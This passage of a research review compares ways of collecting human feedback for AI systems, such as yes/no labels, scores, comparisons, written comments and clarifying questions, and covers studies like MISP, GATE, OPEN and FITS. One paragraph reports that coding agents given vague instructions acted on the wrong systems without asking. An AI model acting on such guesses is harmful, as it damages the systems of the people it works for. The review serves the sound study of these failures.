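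Video-LLaVA did worse with error selection than with yes/no questions, even though marking a word as wrong also indicates that the description is wrong. Shahriari and colleagues suggest that people disagreed about which words to mark, which made the training data noisier.

Rewriting the corrections as full sentences raised Video-LLaVA from 68 to 82 percent, above free text, but raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video by only one point. The researchers conclude from their rewriting experiments that the value of feedback lies in its content, not its format. The Video-LLaVA result suggests otherwise, because only the format of the users' corrections changed.

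Their conclusion is better supported for the labels. Rewriting them cut Video-LLaVA's accuracy to 26 percent, well below the 50 percent expected by chance. Llama 3 had no information about what was wrong with a rejected description, so it made up plausible changes, and Video-LLaVA learned from those. A language model can improve the wording of a user's correction, but it can't recover details the user never gave.

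### The prompt may have contained the answer

All of these accuracy figures may be misleading because the prompt can reveal the answer. It contains the description, the user's feedback, and a question asking whether the information above accurately describes the video. In the paper's yes/no example, the prompt states that the user was asked whether the information was correct and answered "NO", so a model can get the right answer by copying that word, without using the video. With free text, a model can answer "no" whenever the user's sentence differs from the original description.

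The paper mentions no other prompt for testing, so the test prompts appear to have included the feedback as well. If so, the experiment measures how well a model interprets feedback included in its prompt, and does not show that training on feedback made the model better at checking videos by itself. A developer would want that improvement because new descriptions come without a user's verdict. A model that copied users' verdicts perfectly would be exactly as accurate as the users, and the 80 percent for yes/no feedback may reflect only such copying.

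The test set also has only ten clips, so the difference between 80 and 90 percent accuracy is one clip. A model that gets nine right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent. Figures such as 57 and 84 percent can't come from scoring each of ten clips once as right or wrong. They must be averages, perhaps over several users' feedback on each clip, but the paper doesn't explain how they were calculated.

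The two reference points are doubtful as well. Without feedback, both models scored 40 percent, which a model could get by always giving the same answer if that answer was right for four of the ten descriptions. The paper's upper limit, a model trained only on accurate descriptions, scored 100 percent. But the right answer in its training data was presumably always "yes", so its perfect score could just mean that its test descriptions were all accurate too.

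Even if the figures are right, they compare equal numbers of clips, not equal amounts of users' time. Shahriari and colleagues suggest that many reliable labels could be more useful than a few detailed but inconsistent comments, but they did not test this by giving one model extra labels.

Finally, much of the free text may have been corrections rather than comments. The paper's example is a corrected description, "Person carries paper towels up the stairs", with no mention of what was wrong with the original. Someone reviewing a one-sentence description can easily type a better one, but the purchasing manager can't type out the right list of suppliers and has to explain the problem instead.

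Every group in the study reviewed the same faulty outputs, which is one requirement of a fair comparison that many other studies don't meet. The study is good evidence that typing takes much longer than clicking and that the quality of free text falls during a long session, but weak evidence about which kind of feedback improves a model most.

### How consistent people are with themselves

The simplest way to measure consistency is to show people the same thing twice. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, asked 90 crowdworkers to judge a robot arm trying to press a button. Half pressed "good" or "bad", and the other half gave a score from 0 to 10. The workers watched 200 three-second clips and were not told that the second hundred repeated the first.

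The workers who gave labels agreed with themselves 76 percent of the time. Those who gave scores repeated the exact number only 25 percent of the time, but came within one point 58 percent of the time and within two points 78 percent of the time. Two points may sound like a generous allowance. However, two scores picked at random from 0 to 10 would be that close only about 40 percent of the time, whereas two random labels would match 50 percent of the time. On that comparison, the scores were at least as consistent as the labels. (The comparison flatters the scores somewhat if people keep to a small part of the scale.)

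These results also give a rough idea of how many labels are wrong. If each worker had a fixed opinion of every clip and sometimes pressed the wrong button at random, self-agreement of 76 percent would mean an error rate of about 14 percent, which is high for such an easy task. Each label could then carry at most 0.42 bits of information instead of 1. The share of wrong labels could be higher still, because a worker who makes the same mistake both times counts as agreeing.

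Many workers' standards also shifted during the half hour. For 74 of the 90 workers, the average judgement moved by more than 5% of the scale between the first and second halves, and 48 of them became more generous. After correction for the number of tests, the change was statistically significant for 15 of the 45 workers who gave labels and 27 of the 45 who gave scores. If a user's ratings rise over time, therefore, the model hasn't necessarily improved.

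People differed even more from one another. A typical worker's pattern of answers differed significantly from those of 58 percent of the others in the label group and 84 percent in the score group. If one person gives a 6 where another would give an 8, a model trained on pooled scores learns partly from differences between raters.

Scoring took hardly any longer than labelling. The average session lasted 29 minutes and 56 seconds with scores and 29 minutes and 22 seconds with labels, although watching the clips took up about ten minutes of each.

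### Getting more out of ratings

Yu and colleagues then trained a separate robot controller on each person's feedback. Controllers trained on raw scores did about 0.9 points worse than those trained on labels, on a scale from −50 to 14. The extra information in the scores helped only after the researchers adjusted for each person's scoring habits.

The STEADY method sorts one person's scores into a high group and a low group as they arrive, treats the groups as good and bad, and gives more weight to scores that lie clearly on one side. For someone who never scores below 5, a 6 can count as bad. Controllers trained this way scored 4.2 points higher than those trained on labels. Treating every score above 5 as good did not help, so most of the benefit seems to come from adapting to the person and using how strongly they felt. But the task was simple, and the method needs a fair number of scores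 from each person (it uses a cruder rule for the first 20), more than users who rate an answer once a month would provide.

Another approach is to help people score consistently from the start. The interface in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows four examples that the user has already scored next to the new one. Two have predicted scores similar to the new example's, and two show similar movements. Users can revise the old scores and skip an example that is too hard to judge. In a small test, about 300 scores were enough to train a simulated robot to press a button. The old scores give users a reference but also more to read each time.

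### Ratings compared with choices between two outputs

Because people use rating scales differently, developers often ask them which of two outputs is better instead. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested whether this makes judgements more reliable. University students fluent in German and English judged machine translations of talks. Sixteen students rated 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and 14 compared the same translations in 400 pairs, with an option for no preference. A quarter of the items appeared twice.

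The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance alone would produce.

| | 5-point ratings | Choices between two |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with oneself | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between people, after adjusting for each person's scale | 0.28 | Not applicable |
| Between people, keeping only the most self-consistent | 0.51 (8 of 16 people) | 0.39 (5 of 14 people) |

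People were somewhat more consistent with themselves when they chose between two translations than when they rated them, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant. Agreement between people was low for both methods. It was higher for ratings only after adjustments such as shifting a harsh rater's scores upwards, which can't be done with choices.

Students who rated translations struggled to weigh different types of error against each other, or to score a long sentence with a single serious mistake. Students who chose between two translations had trouble when both were similar or equally bad, and they could not indicate whether a tie was between two good translations or two poor ones. The students scored choosing 5.7 for ease and rating 4.8, on a scale where 10 is very easy.

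Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of judgement and used it to improve a translation system. Ratings raised the system's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 27.0 to 28.1, and choices raised it to 27.8. Training on human translations would have added more, up to 7 points, but these gains came from judgements of only 800 translations.

The paper argues that reliable feedback leads to better models, but keeping only the eight most consistent raters did not improve the translation system, even though agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.51. A likely reason is that the researchers had already averaged each translation's ratings over all the raters, so individual errors largely cancelled out. Consistency probably matters more for a deployed model, where each answer usually gets only one rating.

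Kreutzer and colleagues describe an earlier project in which a model failed to learn from about 148,000 ratings by ordinary users, who had scored product titles translated for an online shop on a five-star scale. The same methods had worked with simulated ratings in the same domain, so the researchers blamed unreliable judgements. There were over a hundred times as many ratings as there were translations in the student experiment. The tasks were different, so the contrast doesn't prove that careful raters made the difference, but it suggests that having more ratings can't always make up for noise in them.

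*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), which reviews this work, points out that researchers had been promoting the use of people's choices between two outputs to train language models, but had not checked how reliable those choices were.

A slider lets people show how much better one option is than another. In a user study for *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), robots learned significantly better from sliders than from simple choices between options, and users found the choices only slightly easier. Users didn't feel that the slider let them express more, so their impressions were a poor guide to how much the robots could learn from their feedback.

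### Which kinds of feedback feel like hard work

Effort is more than time, since a quick task can be frustrating and a slow one pleasant. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, compared four ways of teaching a model. Half of their 144 participants taught it to land a simulated spacecraft, and the other half taught it to caption images. Everyone tried all four:

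- **Showing:** fly the spacecraft, or type a one-word caption.
- **Categorizing:** give a thumbs up or down to a flight or a caption.
- **Sorting:** choose the better of two flights or captions.
- **Evaluating:** mark the best part of a flight, or the parts of an image that best justify a caption.

Evaluating was by far the least popular. In both tasks, participants found it the slowest, most frustrating and most demanding. Showing was among the easiest. Koppol and colleagues had expected it to be among the hardest because it offers the most possible responses; someone typing a caption could choose any word in the language. They suggest that people just type what they see, without considering all the options. Participants were also more confident in the captions they typed than in any of their other answers.

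An open text box isn't necessarily harder to use than a button, but the effort depends on what the user has to write. A one-word caption for a photo of a cat is very easy, while a comment on a faulty database query is much harder because the user has to work out what went wrong and then explain it.

The result for evaluating is more worrying because it involves pointing to part of an output, and the position of an error is in theory one of the most useful things a user can supply. In the video study, however, people who clicked on wrong words were faster and gave more consistent feedback than people who typed. The results probably differ because the studies asked different questions. A wrong word in a sentence has clear boundaries, while the part of an image that "best justifies" a caption is vague. Participants in Koppol and colleagues' study were also looking for the best part rather than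 a mistake. An interface that asks users to point to an error should therefore divide the output into pieces they recognise, such as words, steps or the columns of a query.

In the captioning task, participants' reaction times contradicted their own reports of effort. While they worked, they had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, and slow reactions are supposed to indicate a heavy mental load. They reacted fastest during evaluating, which they had rated as the hardest. The researchers suggest that participants spent longer on evaluating and so had more chances to respond to the circle. The self-reports fit the completion times better, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on a single measure of effort.

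Preferences also depended on the task. For landing the spacecraft, participants liked showing best, while for captions they preferred a thumbs up or down. They answered only five questions of each type, so the study provides no evidence about fatigue. It also didn't measure whether detailed feedback becomes less consistent over time, although Shahriari and colleagues cite it for that finding.

### How giving feedback affects trust

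Correcting a model may also change what users think of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people 90 images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes, with deliberate errors in 18 images. All participants judged whether the boxes in each image were correct. One group also had to fix the boxes and believed that the system was learning from their corrections.

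The people who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less. This was true whether its accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent over the session, stayed at 80 percent, or fell from 90 to 70. The researchers attribute this to people remembering errors better when they fix them, because fixing an error takes more time and effort than noting it. The effects were small, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in trust and 3.5 percent of the variation in how far people misjudged the accuracy.

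In this experiment, only the people who fixed boxes were told that the system would learn, so the effect of making corrections could not be separated from the effect of expecting the system to learn. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tested the two separately with 107 people and a system that was always 80 percent accurate. Participants' beliefs about whether the system would learn made no significant difference. The effect of making corrections was weaker than in the earlier experiment. Those who fixed boxes were significantly more likely to think that the system had got worse over time, but their trust was not significantly lower, and the difference in estimated accuracy fell just short of significance.

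The paper's abstract nevertheless repeats the claim that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. Half of the new experiment's conditions reuse data from 2020, so it isn't a fully independent check either. The evidence that corrections reduce trust therefore comes mainly from one experiment with a small effect.

The 2026 paper also includes two experiments with text, involving 144 crowdworkers and 94 students. A classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and showed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants only reviewed the results, others corrected the category, and a third group also chose better words. These differences did not affect trust or perceived accuracy. All three groups thought the classifier was improving, although its accuracy was constant. In the face experiment, people had thought a system with constant accuracy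 was getting worse.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an obvious mistake draws attention to the system's faults, whereas choosing the most relevant words feels more like teaching the system to think as the user does. But the tasks also differed in other ways, such as the classifier giving reasons for its decisions when the face detector didn't, and the researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity directly. Other work has found that control makes people more accepting. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

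None of these experiments tested written comments, and all of them made participants respond to every output. Describing a mistake in words might reduce a user's trust more than pressing a button would, if trust falls because users remember errors. It might instead increase trust if users trust a model more when they feel some control over it, particularly if the next answer is better.

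## Experiments with yes/no questions asked by the system

A yes/no question takes little effort to answer, but it only helps if the system asks about the right thing. To choose a good question, the system has to estimate how likely each possible meaning is, find the question whose answer would reduce its uncertainty most, and update its estimates when the user replies.

### A good question and a bad one

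Suppose the purchasing manager asks which suppliers were late in March. The assistant assigns probabilities to four dates that "March" could refer to: the order date (40 percent), the date the goods arrived (30 percent), the promised delivery date (20 percent) and the invoice date (10 percent). The entropy of this distribution is 1.85 bits.

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, score each possible question by its expected information gain:

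EIG(q) = H(θ) − average of H(θ | reply to q)

Here θ is what the system is meant to learn (the meaning of "March"), H is the entropy, and the average weights each reply by its probability. The table applies the formula to three questions, assuming the manager answers correctly.

| Question | Chance of a yes | Expected gain | Chance that the assistant's best guess is then right |
|---|---|---|---|
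| No question | – | – | 40% |
| "Are you asking about suppliers?" | 100% | 0 bits | 40% |
| "Did you mean the invoice date?" | 10% | 0.47 bits | 50% |
| "Did you mean when the goods arrived or were due?" | 50% | 1 bit | 70% |

The last question is the best because it splits the probability in half. Ten questions that each do this can separate 1,024 possibilities. A yes to the invoice question would identify the meaning, but the answer will probably be no, which would leave three meanings.

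After a reply, the system multiplies each meaning's probability by the chance that a user who intended that meaning would give that reply, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If replies are always correct, a yes to the last question leaves the arrival date at 60 percent and the promised date at 40 percent. If one reply in ten is wrong, the probabilities become 54 percent for the arrival date, 36 for the promised date, 8 for the order date and 2 for the invoice date. Because the order and invoice dates keep some probability, the system can recover from a mistaken reply.

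A question can have high information gain and still not be worth asking. If all four dates produce the same list of suppliers, the question wastes the manager's time, however uncertain the assistant is.

### Yes/no questions about database queries

Researchers tested simpler versions of this idea on database queries well before current assistants existed. DialSQL (2018) looked for errors in a finished query and asked the user to choose among alternatives. *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2019) introduced MISP, a system that asks yes/no questions while an existing model writes the query.

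The model adds one part at a time, such as a column or a condition. If it gives its chosen part a probability below a set threshold, MISP uses a template to ask the user a question, such as "Does the system need to return information about 'place'?" If the user says yes, the model moves on; otherwise, MISP rules out that choice and asks about the next most likely one. It tries up to three alternatives and goes back to the original choice if the user rejects them all.

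With SQLNet, an early query-writing model, MISP raised the share of correct queries on a benchmark of simple questions from 61.5 to 72.9 percent. MISP asked an average of 1.1 questions per query, while DialSQL had reached 69.0 percent with 2.4. A simulated user who knew the correct query answered MISP's questions.

A higher threshold makes MISP ask more often. With a threshold of 95 percent, accuracy rose to 78.2 percent with 1.7 questions per query. When MISP asked about every part, with the same number of alternatives, accuracy reached 87.0 percent but took about seven questions. The difference of nearly nine points is roughly the accuracy lost to errors that MISP didn't ask about because the model's confidence was above the threshold.

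On a benchmark of complex queries, the model got only 19 percent right without help, and asking the user three or four questions per query raised its accuracy by about ten percentage points. But in one version, around 60 percent of the questions were about errors that the user's answers couldn't fix. Either the right option was too far down the model's list to reach when each "no" ruled out only one guess, or an earlier part of the query was already wrong.

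Real people helped much less than simulated ones. Three graduate students each worked through 100 of the simple questions with each of two models. Their answers raised SQLNet's accuracy from 58.0 to 63.3 percent, compared with 77.0 percent for the simulated user. The accuracy of SQLova, a stronger model, rose only from 83.0 to 83.7 percent, compared with 92.0 percent for the simulated user. The students hadn't written the questions and sometimes couldn't tell what they meant. For example, nobody could interpret "name the city for kanjiža" without knowing what Kanjiža is.

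In a further test, Yao and colleagues showed the students the table's contents and the correct query beforehand, and SQLova's accuracy rose to 90.7 percent. Real users don't see the correct query, but they know what they want, so their results would probably fall between those of the two tests.

### Describing the error in a sentence

*Speak to your Parser* (Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah, 2020) let people describe errors in their own words. Ten annotators read plain-language explanations of faulty queries and wrote short comments, such as "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations". A second group paraphrased the comments. The resulting dataset, SPLASH, pairs 9,314 comments with the faulty and correct queries. Each annotation took six minutes on average, far longer than answering a yes/no question, though annotators presumably spent much of that time reading.

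The best model corrected only 25.2 percent of the faulty queries when given one comment on each. In a sample of 200 comments, however, 81.5 percent fully described the fix, 13.5 percent described part of it, and the rest only reworded the original question. The researchers use the 81.5 percent as an estimate of human accuracy, although they didn't have anyone attempt the corrections.

NL-EDIT, the 2021 system described in the first section, raised the correction rate to 41 percent. But a version trained without the comments still corrected 19.8 percent, because it had learned which mistakes the query-writing model tended to make. The comments therefore accounted for only about half of the successful corrections.

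Elgohary and colleagues also tried NL-EDIT on the errors of better query-writing models. Its correction rate fell from 41 percent with the weakest model to 21 percent with the strongest, and the gain in overall accuracy fell from 20.3 points to 4.3. Better models leave fewer errors to fix, which explains part of the fall. The remaining errors were also in more complex queries, where it was harder to find the part a comment referred to. In addition, NL-EDIT had trained only on the weakest model's errors.

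Free text was hard to use because the system had to locate the fault, identify the change the user wanted, and match the user's words to the names in the database. One user asked NL-EDIT to make sure the players were left-handed, which required a condition on the "hand" column, but it added a condition on the birth date instead. A current language model would have little trouble matching "left-handed" to "hand".

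### Editing an explanation

*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents STEPS, a compromise between free-form feedback and yes/no questions. The system describes a query as a series of plain-language steps. Users can rewrite any step that is wrong, and can add or delete steps. STEPS then regenerates only the affected parts of the query. Because each edit identifies the faulty step, the system only has to interpret the change.

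The researchers compared several systems using the same query-writing model and the same complex questions. One system, DIY, lets users swap parts of a query through drop-down menus.

| System | What the user does | Who gave the feedback | Correct queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | – | – | 57.6% |
| MISP | Answers yes/no questions | Simulated user | 64.4% |
| DIY | Chooses from menus | Simulated user | 64.7% |
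| NL-EDIT | Writes one comment | Crowdworkers | 66.6% |
| STEPS | Edits the explanation | Simulated user | 97.9% |

Free text did slightly better than yes/no questions, even though real people wrote the comments and the yes/no answers were always right. The figure for STEPS is less impressive than it looks because its simulated user replaced every faulty step with a paraphrase of the correct one. The test therefore mainly measured how well STEPS could turn an accurate description back into a query.

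The user study is better evidence. Twenty-four people tried STEPS, DIY and MISP, with ten minutes to attempt eight tasks on each system. On average they solved 5.7 tasks correctly with STEPS, 3.5 with DIY and 1.7 with MISP. Half of them found how MISP collected feedback inefficient, and one complained, "I have to keep answering yes or no questions". People who had never used a query language did about as well as experts.

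The study can't show that editing text is better than answering questions, because STEPS was also the only tool that explained the query step by step. Fourteen participants found it hard to understand and check the queries in MISP or DIY, so they may have missed errors that STEPS would have made obvious. The researchers couldn't get NL-EDIT to run, which left the study without a comparison with free-form comments. (A later section covers a live query system that collected feedback through five buttons.)

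### Letting a language model run the interview

The database systems asked about one output, whereas Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people about their general preferences for up to five minutes, then predict their decisions in new cases. In the three versions of their method, GATE, GPT-4 asks yes/no questions ("Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"), asks open-ended questions, or invents examples for the person to label. GPT-4 is prompted to write the most informative question it can, but it doesn't calculate information gain.

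The experiment had 388 participants, with about 20 to 30 for each method in each of three domains. Some people wrote a description of their preferences instead of being interviewed. The researchers scored each method by how much and how quickly it improved GPT-4's predictions.

- **News articles the person would want to read:** All three kinds of interview improved the predictions significantly. They also did better than having people label existing articles, and open-ended questions had the clearest advantage.
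- **When it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread:** All three again improved the predictions significantly. Yes/no questions did better than written descriptions, but there were too few participants to rule out chance.
- **What counts as a valid email address:** Only the invented examples improved the predictions significantly. Written descriptions made them slightly worse.

Of the three versions, only yes/no questions did better than written descriptions in every domain. Participants also found answering them less mentally demanding than writing a description.

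However, participants could type any reply, so these were not strictly yes/no questions. One participant, asked about political articles, wrote that they tried to avoid politics but sometimes read such articles anyway. Another agreed to allow special characters in email addresses, but only the underscore and not the plus sign. Yes/no buttons would not have recorded either qualification, so the results are better evidence for asking narrow questions than for restricting people's answers.

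### Constrained answers and a better learner

Handa and colleagues tested truly constrained answers. Their system, OPEN, combines a language model with the calculation from the start of this section:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. A statistical model represents the reader's preferences as a weight for each feature, with a range of uncertainty around each weight.
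3. The statistical model searches all comparisons between two imaginary articles with two features each, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain. There are 990 distinct comparisons.
4. GPT-4 puts the comparison into words and adds an example headline for each option.
5. The reader picks A or B, the statistical model updates the weights, and the cycle repeats.

About 40 people tested each version for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real news articles. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons. But the best results came when the statistical model both chose the comparisons and used them to make the predictions. Participants reported about the same mental effort with every version.

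Both the questions and the learner affected prediction accuracy. The statistical model predicted people's choices better from comparisons it had chosen than from ones GPT-4 had made up. Given the same questions and answers, it also predicted better than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 was evidently poor at combining many small choices into a consistent set of weights, and much better at using a paragraph about someone's interests.

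This experiment doesn't show that constrained answers contain more information than free text, because the researchers never tested free text with the better learner, a statistical model that can't read open-ended answers. The ten features were also fixed from the start, so if a reader mainly cares about an article's length and length isn't one of them, no number of comparisons will reveal that preference. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models may well be better at learning from a list of choices.

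### Clarifying questions in current assistants

Current assistants write their own questions and decide when to ask them. *LHAW* (2026) used an LLM judge to look for faults in the questions that models asked a simulated user during long tasks. The most common fault was packing several questions into one. Among trials in which a model asked anything, GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38 percent, and Google's Gemini models asked too little in 31 percent. Across all models, they asked too little in 26 percent of these trials, and in 48 percent of those where the task failed. This may be partly because hard tasks need more questions and are also easier to fail.

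*CLEAT* (2026) trains models to decide when a question is worthwhile. It measures how often a model asks a question when instructions are vague, and how often it correctly judges whether to ask across both vague and clear instructions. The second measure is needed because a model that always asked would score perfectly on the first. The *CLEAT* model asked a question for 85.6 percent of vague instructions and made the right decision on 84 percent of all instructions. Other methods that asked at similar rates made noticeably worse decisions.

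A model that acts on a guess instead of asking can do damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave five widely used coding-agent setups, including Claude Code and Codex, vague instructions for managing computer systems. Ambiguity about the target was the main reason agents acted on the wrong one. Their behaviour depended only weakly on cues about how much an action could affect, although a question is more valuable when a mistake would do more harm. A single yes/no question naming the target would prevent this kind of error.

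*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks with simulated users, found that performance often levelled off or fell as the system asked more questions, while the burden on users grew.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 100 tasks based on real freelance software projects. Each model could question a simulated client without limit, then built the software without further help. In a separate run, it answered questions that tested its understanding of what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 87.5 percent on understanding, and 67 percent of its projects passed every test. The two scores were strongly correlated across the nine models (0.89). This could be because good questions lead to good software, or because generally stronger models do better at both.

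The simulated clients in these tests always reply, so the studies provide little evidence of how often real users would ignore a question or be unable to answer it. The studies also don't compare yes/no questions with open ones. The best evidence for that still comes from GATE and OPEN, which both used GPT-4.

### Users check less after answering

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what real people do after an assistant asks them a question. They gave 180 participants everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half first answered two questions with two options each. Everyone then received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, an assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install the lock personally, then recommend one that fit the answer but would arrive after the deadline.

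Participants rated the usefulness of the questions at about 8 out of 10, and only 17 percent agreed that answering them took extra effort. Those who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied than the others. They also spent less time reading each recommendation, averaging 55 seconds compared with 81. They accepted 52 percent of the faulty recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 39 percent.

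Participants were most likely to miss errors in the parts that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60 percent of recommendations with an error in those parts, compared with 43 percent of those with an error elsewhere. They described the error in a written request 23 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for errors elsewhere. Participants may have considered a part settled once they had answered a question about it, or the recommendation may have looked right because it matched their own choice for that part. Zheng and colleagues couldn't separate these two explanations.

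Everyone in the experiment saw the same number of faulty recommendations, but in practice good questions should make errors rarer. At these acceptance rates, questions would have to cut the share of faulty answers by more than a quarter before users accepted fewer errors overall. Participants also lost nothing if they accepted a bad recommendation, and people spending their own money might check more carefully. Still, a system that asks questions may receive fewer comments about its mistakes, which matters when comparing feedback channels.

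### What the system didn't think to ask

With yes/no questions, unlike the other channels, users can correct only what the system asks about. If the manager's March list is wrong because it includes cancelled orders, no question about dates will fix it. MISP's confident errors show the same problem, and choosing questions better wouldn't remove it. Expected information gain ranks questions by how well they separate the meanings on the system's list, so a meaning missing from the list doesn't affect the ranking.

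People often don't know what information to volunteer. In the GATE experiment, participants who had written a description of their reading preferences rated its coverage at 5.3 out of 7, then lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. Another participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. In the OPEN experiment, people's rankings of the features poorly predicted which articles they chose. Clients paid at least $4,000 for each of the freelance projects behind *SWE-Clar*, yet their initial requests often omitted requirements that came up only in later conversation.

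The system's questions and the user's comments can each raise something the other would miss. An assistant can easily allow for both by adding a catch-all option to its question, as in "Did you mean the order date, the delivery date or something else?" *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) classifies such questions as open-ended because the user is no longer restricted to the listed options. The manager can still answer in two words, or write that the list should leave out cancelled orders.

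## Models trained on feedback that people gave

The systems in the previous section mostly used people's answers to fix the current query or prediction. Developers can also save the feedback and train the model on it, so that later users get better answers without correcting anything.

### Several kinds of feedback on the same replies

Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, made the most direct of the older comparisons. They asked crowdworkers to invent tasks for a chatbot that could search the internet, such as finding small dog breeds for people with allergies. Workers then chatted with a bot about these tasks and judged every reply:

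- **Label:** whether the reply was satisfactory.
- **Free text:** if it wasn't, what was wrong with it.
- **Fault category:** whether the bot should have searched for something else, made better use of the search results, or changed its reply in some other way.
- **Correction:** a better search query, the relevant passage from the results, or a better reply, depending on the category.

The bot used the correction in its next turn, so one bad reply didn't ruin the rest of the conversation. The dataset, FITS, contains over 14,000 dialogues. Each worker gave several types of feedback on the same reply, which avoids the problem of users reporting different errors through different channels.

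The researchers trained two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, each with about three billion weights. Both wrote a search query, read the results and composed a reply, but SeeKeR had a separate step for picking out the relevant facts.

Corrections were the easiest feedback to use. The researchers fine-tuned the bot on the better replies that workers had written, and could mix in replies that workers had approved. For module-level feedback, they used the fault category to decide which part of the system to train. For example, they used better search queries to train the query writer, and relevant passages to train the bot to use its search results.

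To use the labels, the researchers first trained a reward model to predict whether a worker would approve of a reply. In reranking, the bot writes several candidate replies and sends the one with the highest predicted reward. This can't help if all the candidates are bad. DIRECTOR, another method from 2022, uses the labels while the bot is writing. A language model produces one token at a time, and its last layer, called a head, gives every possible next token a probability. DIRECTOR adds a second head, a classifier that estimates how well each token would suit an approved reply. It combines the two sets of probabilities to steer the bot away from bad replies at every step. Approved replies train both heads, while rejected replies train only the classifier.

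For free text, the researchers used comment prediction, fine-tuning the bot to produce the worker's comment. A special marker separated this task from ordinary conversation. An assistant trained this way on the purchasing manager's complaint would learn to write "I meant when the goods arrived" rather than a better list of suppliers. Learning to anticipate complaints might also improve the replies, since both tasks use the same weights.

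Crowdworkers then chatted with the trained bots. The table shows the share of replies they considered good and, in brackets, the average rating out of 5 they gave at the end of a conversation.

| Feedback | Training method | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.2% (3.09) | 49.3% (3.52) |
| Free text | Comment prediction | 37.0% (3.22) | 51.3% (3.55) |
| Labels | Reranking | 36.1% (3.00) | 53.7% (3.55) |
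| Labels | DIRECTOR | 37.8% (3.07) | 55.5% (3.48) |
| Corrections to replies | Fine-tuning | 40.3% (3.37) | 52.2% (3.47) |
| Module-level feedback | Fine-tuning | 42.0% (3.35) | 56.7% (3.64) |
| Module-level feedback and labels | DIRECTOR | 47.0% (3.38) | 59.1% (3.73) |

Every type of feedback raised the share of good replies. Module-level feedback helped more than corrections to the final reply, especially with SeeKeR, whose separate steps were easier to train directly. Workers blamed the search query for 11.9 percent of SeeKeR's replies before training, 11.1 percent after training on corrected replies, and 8.6 percent after module-level training. This fits the theory that locating errors helps, and workers needed only a multiple-choice question to locate them.

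The feedback also helped a much larger model, BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion weights. After it was trained on module-level feedback about the smaller bots, 64.8 percent of its replies were good, compared with 43.0 percent for OPT-175B, a model of the same size that was given only a few examples in its prompt. BlenderBot 3 was also trained on other dialogue data, so the feedback doesn't account for the whole difference.

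### Why labels did better than free text

Labels used with DIRECTOR beat free text by 0.8 points for BlenderBot 2 and 4.2 points for SeeKeR. Each type of feedback had its own training method, so these gaps don't show that a comment is worth less than a label. With the same labels, DIRECTOR beat reranking by 1.7 points for BlenderBot 2 and 1.8 for SeeKeR. For BlenderBot 2, that difference is larger than the gap between labels and text, so labels did worse than text when used for reranking.

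Comment prediction was also a crude way to use text, because it never showed the model how a comment should change a reply, whereas DIRECTOR used the labels to influence every token. Workers also gave more labels than text. In the first round of training data, they labelled all of the roughly 38,500 replies, but found faults to describe in only about 18,700 and wrote better replies for only 6,600.

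In the final ratings, though, bots trained on free text scored slightly higher (3.22 and 3.55) than those trained on labels with DIRECTOR (3.07 and 3.48). Xu and colleagues didn't rule out that better methods for learning from text would change the result.

They also point out that they paid people for all this feedback. Ordinary users might stop using a chatbot that kept asking them for details.

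### Asking what the bot should have said

Comment prediction made more sense in its original setting. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding" chatbot that estimated from the conversation whether the user was satisfied. If the user seemed unhappy, the bot asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" It then trained to predict the user's answer.

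In a sample of 200 answers, 53 percent were replies the bot could have used word for word, and another 24.5 percent contained such a reply, so learning to predict the answers was close to learning to reply well. In FITS, workers explained what was wrong, and predicting an explanation is less similar to replying.

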